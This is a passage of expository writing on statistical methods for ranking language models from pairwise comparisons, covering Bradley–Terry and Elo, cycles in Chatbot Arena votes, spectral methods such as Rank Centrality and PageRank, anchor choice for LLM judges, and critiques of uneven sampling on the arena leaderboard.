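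Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran a stricter test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes, with 50 items in each task. They measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with simulated data from a single ordering. The simulations assumed only that a larger gap in scores makes a win more likely, not that the probability follows Bradley–Terry's logistic curve. In nearly all cases, the real choices were less consistent than the simulated ones, even when they analysed each prompt wording and order of presentation separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman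 over the athlete.

### Cycles in human arena votes

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, ran the simulation test on human votes from 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes and took the largest connected group, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% across 2,000 sets of votes simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. Fewer than 1% of the simulated sets reached the observed share (p = 0.008).

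More than half of the observed cyclic share is therefore about what noise alone would produce. The rest appears to be real, though the evidence is not very strong. The excess remained significant when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008). It was no longer significant at the 5% level when ties counted as half-wins, the rule the arena adopted in December 2023 (p = 0.06). The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but with so few votes per pair this could be chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics prompts.

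Xing concludes that no single score per model can represent these votes, but the test supports only the narrower conclusion that they depart from Bradley–Terry's log-odds. Conflicting margins like those of B, C and D would also produce a cyclic share above the noise level, and in that case a score with a differently shaped curve might fit the votes. The paper doesn't count circular triads or test whether the majorities in any of them are reliable.

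Other studies reject the Bradley–Terry model for arena votes. It failed a likelihood-ratio test on all eight datasets in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), including one from an AI arena. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 won a majority against every other model selected from an early Chatbot Arena dataset, but no complete ranking of the selected models agreed with all the results. A leaderboard can therefore have one model that beats all the others and still have cycles among the rest.

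*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) also uses arena votes to test the assumption that each model has a single score, and links its failure to how similar the models' answers are. Arena data cannot show whether this similarity affects each voter's choice directly or whether voters disagree about features that related models share.

### How consistent voters can produce a cycle

Vote totals can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose 30 voters rank three models A, B, C; another 30 rank them B, C, A; and another 30, C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60–30. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses it to show that three people with different rankings are enough to produce preferences that no single score can represent.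 Different kinds of prompts can have the same effect as different groups of voters. One model might be best at code, another at fiction and a third at arithmetic.

A voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three results in a cycle, so disagreement among such voters cannot make the three winning shares add up to more than 2. In the four-model example, the shares are 67%, 80% and 67%, which add up to 2.13. The excess is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be sampling error. If it is real, either some voters were inconsistent or the three pairs were judged by different people or on different prompts. Such differences in voters or prompts are quite possible in an arena, where each vote covers only one pair.

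Chawla and colleagues apply the same idea to a single language model. They assume that each answer follows one of several consistent rankings, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, except for some answers that are purely random. This mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas. A mixture of rankings doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, however, because in several cases, including both of Gemma 3 12B's factual tasks, the fit produced just one ranking even though the earlier test had detected too much inconsistency for one.

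Xing proposes limited attention as another cause. Voters may easily notice a small difference in style but miss a large difference in accuracy, so a near-even vote can mean either that two answers are equally good or that the better one is hard to recognise. If this difficulty varies between pairs, the margins will conflict. In Xing's example, A narrowly beats both B and C, and B beats C by log-odds five times as large. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, but Bradley–Terry puts B first, which is an ordinal violation. The arena data cannot show whether limited attention or disagreement among voters caused the observed conflicts.

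### Ratings that can represent cycles

With one score per model, the predicted log-odds for any pair are the difference between the two models' scores, and these differences add up to zero around any loop. A single score per model therefore cannot reproduce a cycle, which is why the Bradley–Terry fit predicted a near tie between B and C even though B won 72–18. In the example, this loses about 0.09 bits of information per vote compared with predicting each pair from its own record. In Xing's arena data, the loss is only 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise, so real arena votes are far less cyclic than the example.

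To represent a cycle, a model needs more than one number. Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed such a rating in 2016, which they called blade-chest. Each competitor has a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for vulnerability, and each of these can be a list of several numbers. In the simplest version they are single numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds that i beats j are

$$m_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

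If every $b_i$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the $b_i$ can vary, the log-odds no longer have to add up to zero around a loop.

Two numbers per model are enough to reproduce all five results in the example exactly. With base-2 logarithms, one solution is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_i$ | –0.5 | 1 | 0 | –1 |
| $b_i$ | –1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

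For B against C, the formula gives 1 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 2, which is the base-2 logarithm of the observed ratio of 4. For the missing pair, A against D, it gives (−0.5) × 1 − (−1) × (−1) = −1.5, which makes D the favourite by 2.83 to 1. Least squares gave the same odds, but in A's favour. Every other exact fit with two numbers per model also favours D by 2.83 to 1, but with four numbers per model, an exact fit can give any prediction for this pair.

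The perfect fit is therefore no reason to believe that D would win. Fitting the five results used all the information in them, leaving nothing to check the prediction against. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) reduces the risk of overfitting by requiring the whole table of log-odds to be approximately low rank, meaning close to a table that a few numbers per competitor could generate. This limits the table's complexity, and the method uses held-out matches to decide how strict the limit should be. It predicted matches in the video game StarCraft II better than Bradley–Terry did, but was slightly worse for tennis, where cycles seem to be rare.

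These models predict the winner of each match but don't rank the competitors. Lee and Chen suggest ranking competitors by their average strength against a chosen set of opponents. In the two-number solution, the average chance of beating the other three models is 60% for B, 56% for C, 42.4% for D and 42.0% for A. A falls from second place under Bradley–Terry to last, mainly because of the prediction for a match that was never played. The order also depends on the choice of opponents. Against B and C alone, A's average is 50% and D's is 27%, which puts A well ahead of D again.

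## Unequal opponents and the choice of which pairs to compare

C's share of votes won is higher than A's (56% against 50%) only because C played the weak model D and A did not. Bradley–Terry and the matrix methods all put A above C, and logarithmic least squares shows most clearly why. If we divide each of its equations by the model's number of opponents, the model's score becomes the average score of its opponents plus its average observed lead over them. In Elo points, with the four scores averaging zero, the sums are:

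| | Opponents' average score | Average lead over them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | –20 | 80 | 60 |
| A | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| C | –10 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 45 | –181 | –135 |

C's results were 40 points better than A's, but its opponents were 55 points weaker, so A finishes 15 points ahead.

This correction amounts to a prediction about the missing match between A and D. Suppose they now met for 90 votes, so that every pair had the same number. A would need 60 wins over D to equal C's 150 wins from 270 votes, and with exactly 60, both least squares and Bradley–Terry would rate A and C as equal. Both methods currently keep A ahead because, from the existing votes, they predict that A would win more than this two-thirds share: 73% under Bradley–Terry and 74% under least squares.

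### A walk from losers to winners

Saaty's eigenvector comes from a matrix of win ratios. Another family of eigenvector methods uses shares of votes won, which stay between 0 and 1 even when one side wins every vote. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) describes a walker who moves between models and tends to go from losers to winners. A model's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends at that model.

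In the example, the largest number of opponents that any model has faced is three, so at each step the walker picks each opponent of the current model with probability 1/3. It moves to the chosen opponent with a probability equal to that opponent's share of the votes between the two models, and otherwise stays where it is. A has only two opponents, so a third of the time the walker at A picks no opponent and stays there.

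From A, the walker goes to B with probability 1/3 × 30/90 = 1/9 and to C with probability 1/3 × 60/90 = 2/9. The full set of probabilities, in forty-fifths, is:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 25 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 12 | 23 |

In the long run, the walker must arrive at each model as often as it leaves. Writing $\pi_i$ for the share of time spent at model i, this gives

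$$\begin{aligned} 15\pi_A &= 10\pi_B + 5\pi_C\\ 18\pi_B &= 5\pi_A + 12\pi_C + 10\pi_D\\ 22\pi_D &= 5\pi_B + 3\pi_C. \end{aligned}$$

The equation for C follows from the other three, so it can be replaced by the condition that the shares add up to 1. The solution is 0.303 for A, 0.322 for B, 0.265 for C and 0.109 for D, which again gives the order B, A, C, D. In Elo points above D, the scores are 188 for B, 177 for A and 154 for C, compared with 188, 176 and 164 under Bradley–Terry. If the walker starts at a random model, C is still ahead of A after two steps, and A overtakes it on the third.

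Rank Centrality recovers the Bradley–Terry strengths when that model is true. Suppose there are so many votes that each share equals its Bradley–Terry probability, and that the walker's time is divided in proportion to the strengths γ. The rate of moves from i to j is then proportional to

$$\gamma_i \times \frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

Swapping i and j leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions cancel for every pair. The division of time is therefore stable, and if the comparison graph is connected, it is the only stable one. Missing pairs don't affect its stability, because moves cancel separately within each pair that was compared.

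In the example, the moves do not cancel. The walker goes from B to A more often than back, from A to C more often than back, and from C to B more often than back, so it keeps circling the triad. To see why the scores then differ from the Bradley–Terry fit, let $s_{ij}$ be i's share of the $n_{ij}$ votes against j. The conditions for model i can be written as

$$\text{Rank Centrality:}\quad \sum_j \left(s_{ij}\pi_j - s_{ji}\pi_i\right) = 0$$

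$$\text{Bradley–Terry:}\quad \sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}\left(s_{ij}\gamma_j - s_{ji}\gamma_i\right) = 0.$$

Bradley–Terry gives a pair more influence if it has more votes and less if the two models are strong. Basic Rank Centrality does neither, so in the earlier example with X, Y and Z, the ten votes between X and Z lead it to rank Z first and X last. Multiplying each pair's moves in both directions by its number of votes fixes this and preserves the cancellation. X then finishes 137 points above Z and Y finishes 67 above Z, within about a point of the Bradley–Terry ratings.

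Negahban and colleagues applied Rank Centrality to international one-day cricket results from 2012. England and Scotland had both won 60% of their matches, but the method ranked England third of 16 teams and Scotland twelfth, because it gives more weight to wins over strong teams.

Small samples can still distort Rank Centrality's rankings. In the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American motor racing series, two drivers each entered one race and finished fourth in it. Basic Rank Centrality ranked them first and second of 83 drivers. Adding three imaginary wins for each driver in every pair that had raced each other moved them to 11th and 12th, and put a driver who had entered all 36 races first. The imaginary wins also keep the random walk from getting stuck at an unbeaten competitor.

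In simulations with 400 items and results generated by a Bradley–Terry model, Rank Centrality had almost the same error as maximum likelihood. Plain win rates and Saaty's matrix of win ratios kept a fixed error however many votes each pair received. For Saaty's method, this holds only when the gaps are left uncorrected. With unlimited votes the ratios would be consistent, so Harker's matrix would return the true strengths. In the four-model example, leaving the gap between A and D at zero without adding to the diagonal also changes the ranking, moving C narrowly ahead of A.

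### How PageRank differs

PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page introduced in 1998 to rank web pages, also scores each item by how often a random walker visits it. When PageRank is applied to votes, each link runs from the loser to the winner. It differs from Rank Centrality in two ways.

The first is normalisation. The PageRank walker follows a link at every step, choosing among the current model's links in proportion to the votes it lost. The walker therefore stays no longer at a model that seldom loses than at one that often loses. The second is damping. With a small probability, usually 15%, the walker ignores the links and jumps to any model at random. Damping guarantees a unique answer even for a disconnected graph, but how models in separate groups rank relative to each other then depends on the jumps as well as the votes.

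| Method | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.297 | 0.319 | 0.276 | 0.108 | B, A, C, D |
| Rank Centrality | 0.303 | 0.322 | 0.265 | 0.109 | B, A, C, D |
| Saaty's matrix, gap left at zero | 0.265 | 0.391 | 0.268 | 0.076 | B, C, A, D |
| PageRank without damping | 0.252 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.133 | B, C, A, D |
| PageRank with 15% damping | 0.247 | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.149 | B, C, A, D |

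PageRank puts C back above A, and the cause is the normalisation. If Bradley–Terry were true and every pair that met had the same number of votes, the undamped walker's time at model i would be proportional to

$$\sum_{j\ \text{met by}\ i} \frac{\gamma_i\gamma_j}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

The sum has one term per opponent, so meeting more opponents raises a model's score even if the model plays no better. C's sum has three terms and A's has two.

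This flaw matters less when competitors have about the same number of opponents. Negahban and colleagues randomly deleted pairs from a *Washington Post* poll in which readers had compared every pair of 67 political figures and groups. The undamped walk's ranking was about as stable as those of Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood. On a leaderboard, the number of opponents varies with a model's age and its maker's standing, so PageRank in this form is a poor choice.

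### When some pairs are more likely to meet

The accuracy of Rank Centrality depends on how the comparisons are spread across pairs of models. Negahban and colleagues proved an error bound that involves the spectral gap of the comparison graph, which measures how quickly the position of a random walk on the graph stops depending on where it started. If two groups of models have many comparisons within each group but few between them, the walk stays in one group for a long time, and the gap is small. The number of comparisons the bound requires grows with the inverse square of the gap. The researchers therefore advise anyone who can choose which pairs to compare to pick pairs that make the gap large.

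Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, studied ranking when some pairs are more likely to be compared than others. Every pair has at least a probability p of being compared, and an imaginary adversary, which represents ordinary unevenness in the data, can raise that probability for any pairs. One of their examples is a project that adds new items halfway through, much as an arena adds new models, so the original items have more comparisons with one another than with the newcomers.

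For n items and k comparisons per pair that met, they bound the largest error in any score, relative to the largest true score, by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npk}}.$$

This is the same rate as for evenly sampled pairs. It holds if the spectral gap does not shrink towards zero as n grows and no item's comparisons are too concentrated on a few others. It can still hold when items fall into groups, as long as pairs within a group are at most a fixed number of times more likely to be compared than pairs from different groups.

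Outside these conditions, extra comparisons can make the method worse, because adding a link to a graph sometimes reduces its spectral gap. For example, new links inside a group of models that are already compared often keep the random walk there for longer. The extra votes still contain information. If the comparison graph is treated as an electrical network, adding a link never increases the resistance between two models.

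Lee and colleagues restore the gap by giving each pair a weight between 0 and 1, chosen by an optimisation procedure that reduces the influence of overrepresented parts of the graph. These weights do not reflect precision, since every pair that met was compared the same number of times. In one simulation, a third of the items formed a group whose members were compared with each other and with every item in a second group, but with none in the third. Few of the remaining pairs were compared. As the number of items rose from 30 to 135, the unweighted gap shrank towards zero while the weighted gap stayed roughly constant, and weighting reduced the largest error. Weighting made little difference when pairs were sampled evenly.

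The bounds can guide design, but they provide no guarantee for any existing leaderboard. The unweighted theorem requires np to be at least 10,240 times log n, which is impossible with fewer than about 100,000 models even if every pair is compared. The weighted version requires at least 10,240 comparisons for each compared pair, about a hundred times the average number of votes per possible pair in Text Arena.

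### Even matching makes win rates sufficient

All these corrections are needed because models face different opponents. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* proves that if every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the models in the same order as their win rates.

The proof starts from the Bradley–Terry equations, which set each model's actual wins equal to its expected wins. Dividing by the number of votes per pair gives

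$$\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

If we add 1/2 to both sides, as if model i had also drawn with itself, the sum on the right runs over all the models, including i. The right side is then the same function for every model, evaluated at $R_i$. This function increases with the rating, so a model with a higher total on the left must have a higher rating.

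When models are matched evenly, Bradley–Terry ranks them by average win rate, even if the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model and contain cycles or conflicting margins. The paper's more general version allows some models to appear more often than others, as long as opponents are drawn independently of which model they face. If the true win probabilities also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition described earlier, average win rates give the true order once there are enough votes. If we know only that the better model wins more than half the time, average win rates can give the wrong order, and Bradley–Terry will give the same wrong order.

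Higher-rated models in the arena tend to face higher-rated opponents. In a dataset of about 1.5 million arena votes, the paper found a correlation of 0.37 between opponents' ratings, close to the 0.40 for online chess. Random pairing would give a correlation of about zero.

A counterexample shows how much damage uneven matching can do. Five players have a true order from 1 to 5 that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but only four of the ten pairs meet:

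| Match | First player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |

Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of matches and player 5 in 99%, but it plays neither. Player 3 gets a high rating because it beats player 5 overwhelmingly, while player 2's rating depends on its matches against player 4, which barely beats player 5. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry rates player 3 about 640 Elo points above player 2.

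The confidence intervals do not reveal this error. In a simulation of 10,000 games, with intervals computed by resampling, as Chatbot Arena once did, the intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart but in the wrong order. Resampling measures how much the ratings would vary if the same pairs had produced different results, and does not account for pairs that never met.

A matrix method would produce the same error. The four matches form a spanning tree, so Harker's matrix, least squares and Rank Centrality all reproduce the ratios from those matches exactly, and every measure of inconsistency is zero. Only another match, such as player 2 against player 3, could reveal the error.

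### Which matches to arrange

Whoever chooses the matches has to balance precision for individual pairs against precision across the whole ranking. For the same number of votes, close matches give a more precise estimate of the gap between two models. By the precision formula given earlier, a pair that splits 90–10 needs about 2.8 times as many votes as an even pair for the same accuracy. But if models meet only their neighbours in the ranking, the gap between the top and the bottom has to be estimated by adding up a long chain of smaller gaps. A chain of twenty equally accurate links has 20 times the variance of one link.

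In each round of a Swiss-system chess tournament, the organisers pair teams that have similar scores so far and have not yet met, which favours close matches. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, 149 teams played 11 rounds, and only 810 of the 11,026 possible pairs met, or 7.3%. Csató and Bozóki describe how Csató ranked the teams from these results with both least squares and the eigenvector method. Each match was played on four boards and could end in nine different scores, which Csató converted into matrix entries on four different scales. Least squares required only solving a system of linear equations. The eigenvector method required filling the matrix's 10,216 gaps with values that minimised its largest eigenvalue. Starting from the least-squares values saved a great deal of computing time because the two methods usually give similar weights.

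The teams were well connected, with about 11 opponents each, even though almost 93% of the pairs were missing. If every model in Text Arena met 11 others, fewer than 3% of the pairs of models would have votes. The arrangement of the filled entries therefore matters more than their percentage.

Csató and Bozóki report that one study, covering up to six alternatives, identified which sets of comparisons give weights closest, on average, to those from the complete matrix. It then found an order of questions that produces as many of these sets as possible along the way, so that a respondent can quit early with little loss. An experiment with real respondents supported the results. The method examines the possible comparison graphs, and their number soon becomes unmanageable as alternatives are added.

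Designs with reference alternatives work for any number of alternatives. In the best–worst method, the decision maker first picks the best and worst alternatives, then compares every other alternative with those two. This takes 2n – 3 comparisons, or 841 for 422 models, instead of 88,831 for all pairs. The final weights can contradict the initial picks. In an example with six alternatives, the alternative picked as best beats each of the others by two to one, but a second alternative beats the worst by nine to one. Least squares then ranks the second alternative first, with a weight of 27.8 out of 100 against 26.5. Such reversals are rare, occurring in only 56 of the 134 million possible matrices of this kind with six alternatives and entries from 2 to 9. The greater difficulty for a leaderboard is that its designers have to know the best and worst models in advance.

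### Judging every model against one anchor

Comparing every model with a single anchor requires the fewest pairs. For 22 models, that is 21 pairs instead of all 231. Automated benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use this design, with a language model as the judge.

If the models are about equally strong and the Bradley–Terry model is true, the estimated gap between any two of n models has a variance proportional to (n – 1)/V in a round robin with V votes. With an anchor and the same number of votes, the variance is twice as large for two models other than the anchor, because in the electrical picture the current between them passes through two links in a row.

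The accuracy of the ranking depends heavily on which model is the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Their five judges also compared every pair of models, making about 866,000 judgments in all. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818. The ranking from o3 also had the lowest correlation with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, 0.324 compared with 0.581 for the best anchor. The strongest and weakest models were also the worst anchors with the other judges and on AlpacaEval.

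A strong anchor wastes judgments because it wins too often. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others rank. On average, two models received different verdicts on 45% of prompts when the anchor was o3, compared with 61% when it was o3 Mini. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. Detecting this reliably takes 617 such prompts, which means 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3. Both totals exceed the benchmark's 750 prompts.

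Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked anchor, and advise against using an anchor to compare three or fewer models. They found that the choice of anchor affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge. A mid-ranked anchor makes better use of a limited number of comparisons, but the comparison graph is still a spanning tree, so some direct matches between the other models would be needed to reveal any conflicts.

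### A gap left by a retired model

Retiring models also creates gaps in an arena's comparisons. GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, left the arena on 27 June 2023, when OpenAI's service switched automatically to the June version. Its rating relative to later models then depended on opponents that stayed in the arena long enough to be compared with both.

GPT-3.5 Turbo provides a partial check on whether a change in voters explains the 49-point lead of GPT-4's March version, GPT-4-0314, over its June version. Arena rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's March version 1106 and its June version 1112. If changes among voters had favoured all the March models, GPT-3.5 Turbo's March version should have benefited too. This is only one pair, and a change in the prompts could have affected GPT-4 differently. When the organisers brought GPT-4-0314 back, they also matched it directly against its successor.

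### Unequal sampling on the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of how the arena chose its matches. It combines several datasets covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the study began after they noticed that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

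The researchers measured a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles that included it. The highest daily rate for any model from OpenAI or Google was 34%, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the startup Reka. They collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, or around 65 a day if spread evenly. With so few battles a day, the highest rate is partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Over the longer period, they estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

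If the Bradley–Terry model were true, unequal sampling would make some ratings more precise than others but would not bias them. Ten times as many votes narrow a confidence interval by a factor of about three. When the model is false, the choice of opponents can change the ranking, as the five-player example shows.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. These 205 included 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. To test how retirement affects rankings, they simulated battles among four models, mostly on one kind of task at first and mostly on another later. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three. Real prompts also change over time, and the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But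 the simulated switch was almost complete, and the models' strengths differed sharply between the two tasks, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it distorted the arena's.

The researchers also warn that retirements could disconnect the comparison graph. This risk seems smaller, because a retired model's votes still count and can link newer models to older ones.

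Singh and colleagues also found that some companies could test several unreleased versions and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4. To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The two scores' confidence intervals of about 20 points either way imply a standard error of about 10. The best score among 27 identical copies would therefore exceed the true score by about 20 points on average, through luck alone. If the versions differed, the increase would be larger, but some of it would come from choosing a better model.

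A company that takes part in more battles also collects more prompts to train on. The researchers trained three versions of a small model, with arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard prompts were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. A language model judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the gain in human votes.

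According to Singh and colleagues, the arena committed in December 2024 to a consistent sampling rate across models. The 2026 rules described earlier still allow exceptions for new and leading models. Singh and colleagues would prefer a rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed, which sends votes to the pairs where they reduce uncertainty most. That rule would narrow the confidence intervals faster, but it would also tend to match models of similar strength, which would make the ranking depend more on whether the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

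## What tests on sports and AI data show

Uneven matching does little harm if the Bradley–Terry model is nearly correct. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* rejected the model on all eight sets of results it tested, including arena votes. A false model can still predict well, however, and more flexible ratings predicted the arena votes no better.

### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

The datasets cover chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, the board game Renju, the video game StarCraft, the card game Hearthstone and 1,493,621 battles among 129 models in Chatbot Arena. The researchers randomly split each dataset in half and fitted ratings to the first half. They then fitted Bradley–Terry to the second half twice, once in the usual way and once with the two competitors' first-half ratings as extra terms. If Bradley–Terry were correct, the extra terms could improve the fit only by chance, and the probability of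 so large an improvement would be below one in 10 billion for chess, Go, Scrabble, Renju and StarCraft, and below one in 10,000 for tennis.

On the arena votes, this test did not reject the model. The researchers then tried different extra terms from a blade-chest rating with one blade number and one chest number per AI model. These terms improved the fit (p = 0.001). Trying a second test roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm, but only to about 0.002.

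In a third version, the extra terms were the two models' online Elo ratings just before each battle. This version allows for matchmaking that depends on earlier results, and it rejected the model on the arena votes with a p-value below one in 10 billion. But online ratings also vary with when the battle took place, so the rejection could come from changes in the prompts, voters or hosted models over time, even if a single score per model worked well at any given moment.

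With about 750,000 battles in each half, a test can detect departures too small to matter. The size of the prediction errors is more informative.

### Predicting the next result

The researchers ran several rating systems through each dataset one game at a time. Each system predicted the result, then updated its ratings. A system's score is its average log loss, where the loss for one game is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Lower scores are better, and a system that always predicts 50% scores 0.6931.

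Elo and Glicko give each competitor a single score. Two other systems can represent cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. One, a blade-chest rating, gives each competitor four blade numbers and four chest numbers. The other keeps a separate win rate for every pair, starting from an imaginary 5–5 record.

| Data | Games per competitor | Elo | Glicko | Blade-chest | Separate win rates |
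|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| AI arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

In tennis, using a separate win rate for each pair of players achieved only 16% of Elo's improvement over coin tossing. The 7,245 players form about 26 million pairs but played only 190,230 matches, so a pair's win rate was seldom based on many matches. In the arena, where each possible pair had 181 battles on average, separate win rates achieved 96% of Elo's improvement.

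The arena scores are so close that their order means little. Elo's loss was 0.0004 lower than the blade-chest rating's, which is about how much the loss would rise from misjudging the gap between two evenly matched models by 10 Elo points. The researchers also tuned each system's settings on the same games they used to score it, and they give no margins of error for the losses.

Unlike the version of Elo that the arena gave up in 2023, the version tested here uses a step size that shrinks as games accumulate, so its ratings settle. The arena result therefore supports giving each model a single score, but provides little evidence about online Elo with a constant K.

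Single-score systems did not perform best on every dataset. Both systems that can represent cycles beat Elo and Glicko on Hearthstone, where the competitors are 27 types of card deck. On Go, the blade-chest rating beat Elo, 0.6372 to 0.6443 (lower is better), but TrueSkill, which also ranks players by a single skill estimate, beat both with 0.6321.

### Why sparse data favour simple ratings

The researchers explain these results by splitting each system's loss into two parts:

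$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss of the best fixed ratings} + \text{regret}.$$

The best fixed ratings are the ones an analyst would choose after seeing all the games. Regret is the extra loss the system incurs because it has to learn as it goes. A more flexible system can fit the games better, but it needs more of them to find its best ratings. When games are scarce, its higher regret can outweigh its better fit.

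Elo's regret is bounded because each update is a gradient step on a convex loss. For N players and T games, the average regret per game is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$ if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. This bound holds for any sequence of results, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false or the players' abilities change. It does not cover the blade-chest model, whose loss is not convex. The system with a separate win rate for each pair of players must estimate $N(N-1)/2$ numbers instead of N.

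The bound is too loose to explain the actual scores. Under the researchers' assumptions, its constant is about 21, which gives a bound on regret of 0.20 for the arena and 4.1 for tennis. Predicting a 50% chance for each side in every game gives a total loss of only 0.69. The theorem supports the general pattern that regret falls as each player plays more games, but simulations are better evidence of when this matters.

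The researchers simulated sets of 100,000 games from tables of win probabilities that had a clear order of players but violated Bradley–Terry. With 1,000 players and about 200 games each, Elo predicted better than the flexible systems. With 100 players and 2,000 games each, the flexible systems could predict better than Elo if their best fixed ratings fitted the data better. Systems that predicted well also tended to put more pairs of players in the right order. In real data on Go and on a mixture of chess variants, the blade-chest rating did better than Elo when the data included only very active players.

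The best fixed blade-chest ratings fit the arena votes hardly better than the best fixed Bradley–Terry ratings. A shortage of votes cannot explain this near tie, because the arena has far more games per competitor than the other datasets in the table, which by the reasoning above should favour flexible ratings. The votes contain little that a single score per model misses, as in Xing's smaller sample.

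This is more reassuring about the average vote than about the ranking, because average loss gives the most weight to pairs with many votes. A model compared with few opponents could be badly misplaced without noticeably changing the average, and pairs that were never compared do not affect it at all.

### Seventy-two methods on mathematics questions

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* is the broadest comparison of ranking methods, and it uses right and wrong answers instead of votes. It applied 72 methods to 20 reasoning models, counting three effort settings of one model separately. The models answered 30 questions from each of four mathematics competitions, 80 times per question. For the methods that need pairwise results, one model beats another when it solves a question that the other gets wrong on the same trial, and they tie if both succeed or both fail. Each pair has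 2,400 comparisons per competition.

The reference ranking was based on average accuracy over all 80 trials. Depending on the competition, its mean Kendall correlation with the other 71 rankings was 0.93 to 0.95, and 19 to 34 methods reproduced it exactly. The lowest correlations, from 0.68 to 0.79, came mostly from voting rules.

The following table gives each method's average correlation with all the others. A dash marks a value that the paper leaves out.

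| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BrUMO 2025 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.962 |
| PageRank | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.962 |
| Spectral method | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.962 |
| HodgeRank on win rates | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.962 |
| HodgeRank on log-odds | 0.935 | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
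| Bradley–Terry without ties | 0.940 | 0.916 | 0.950 | 0.938 | – |
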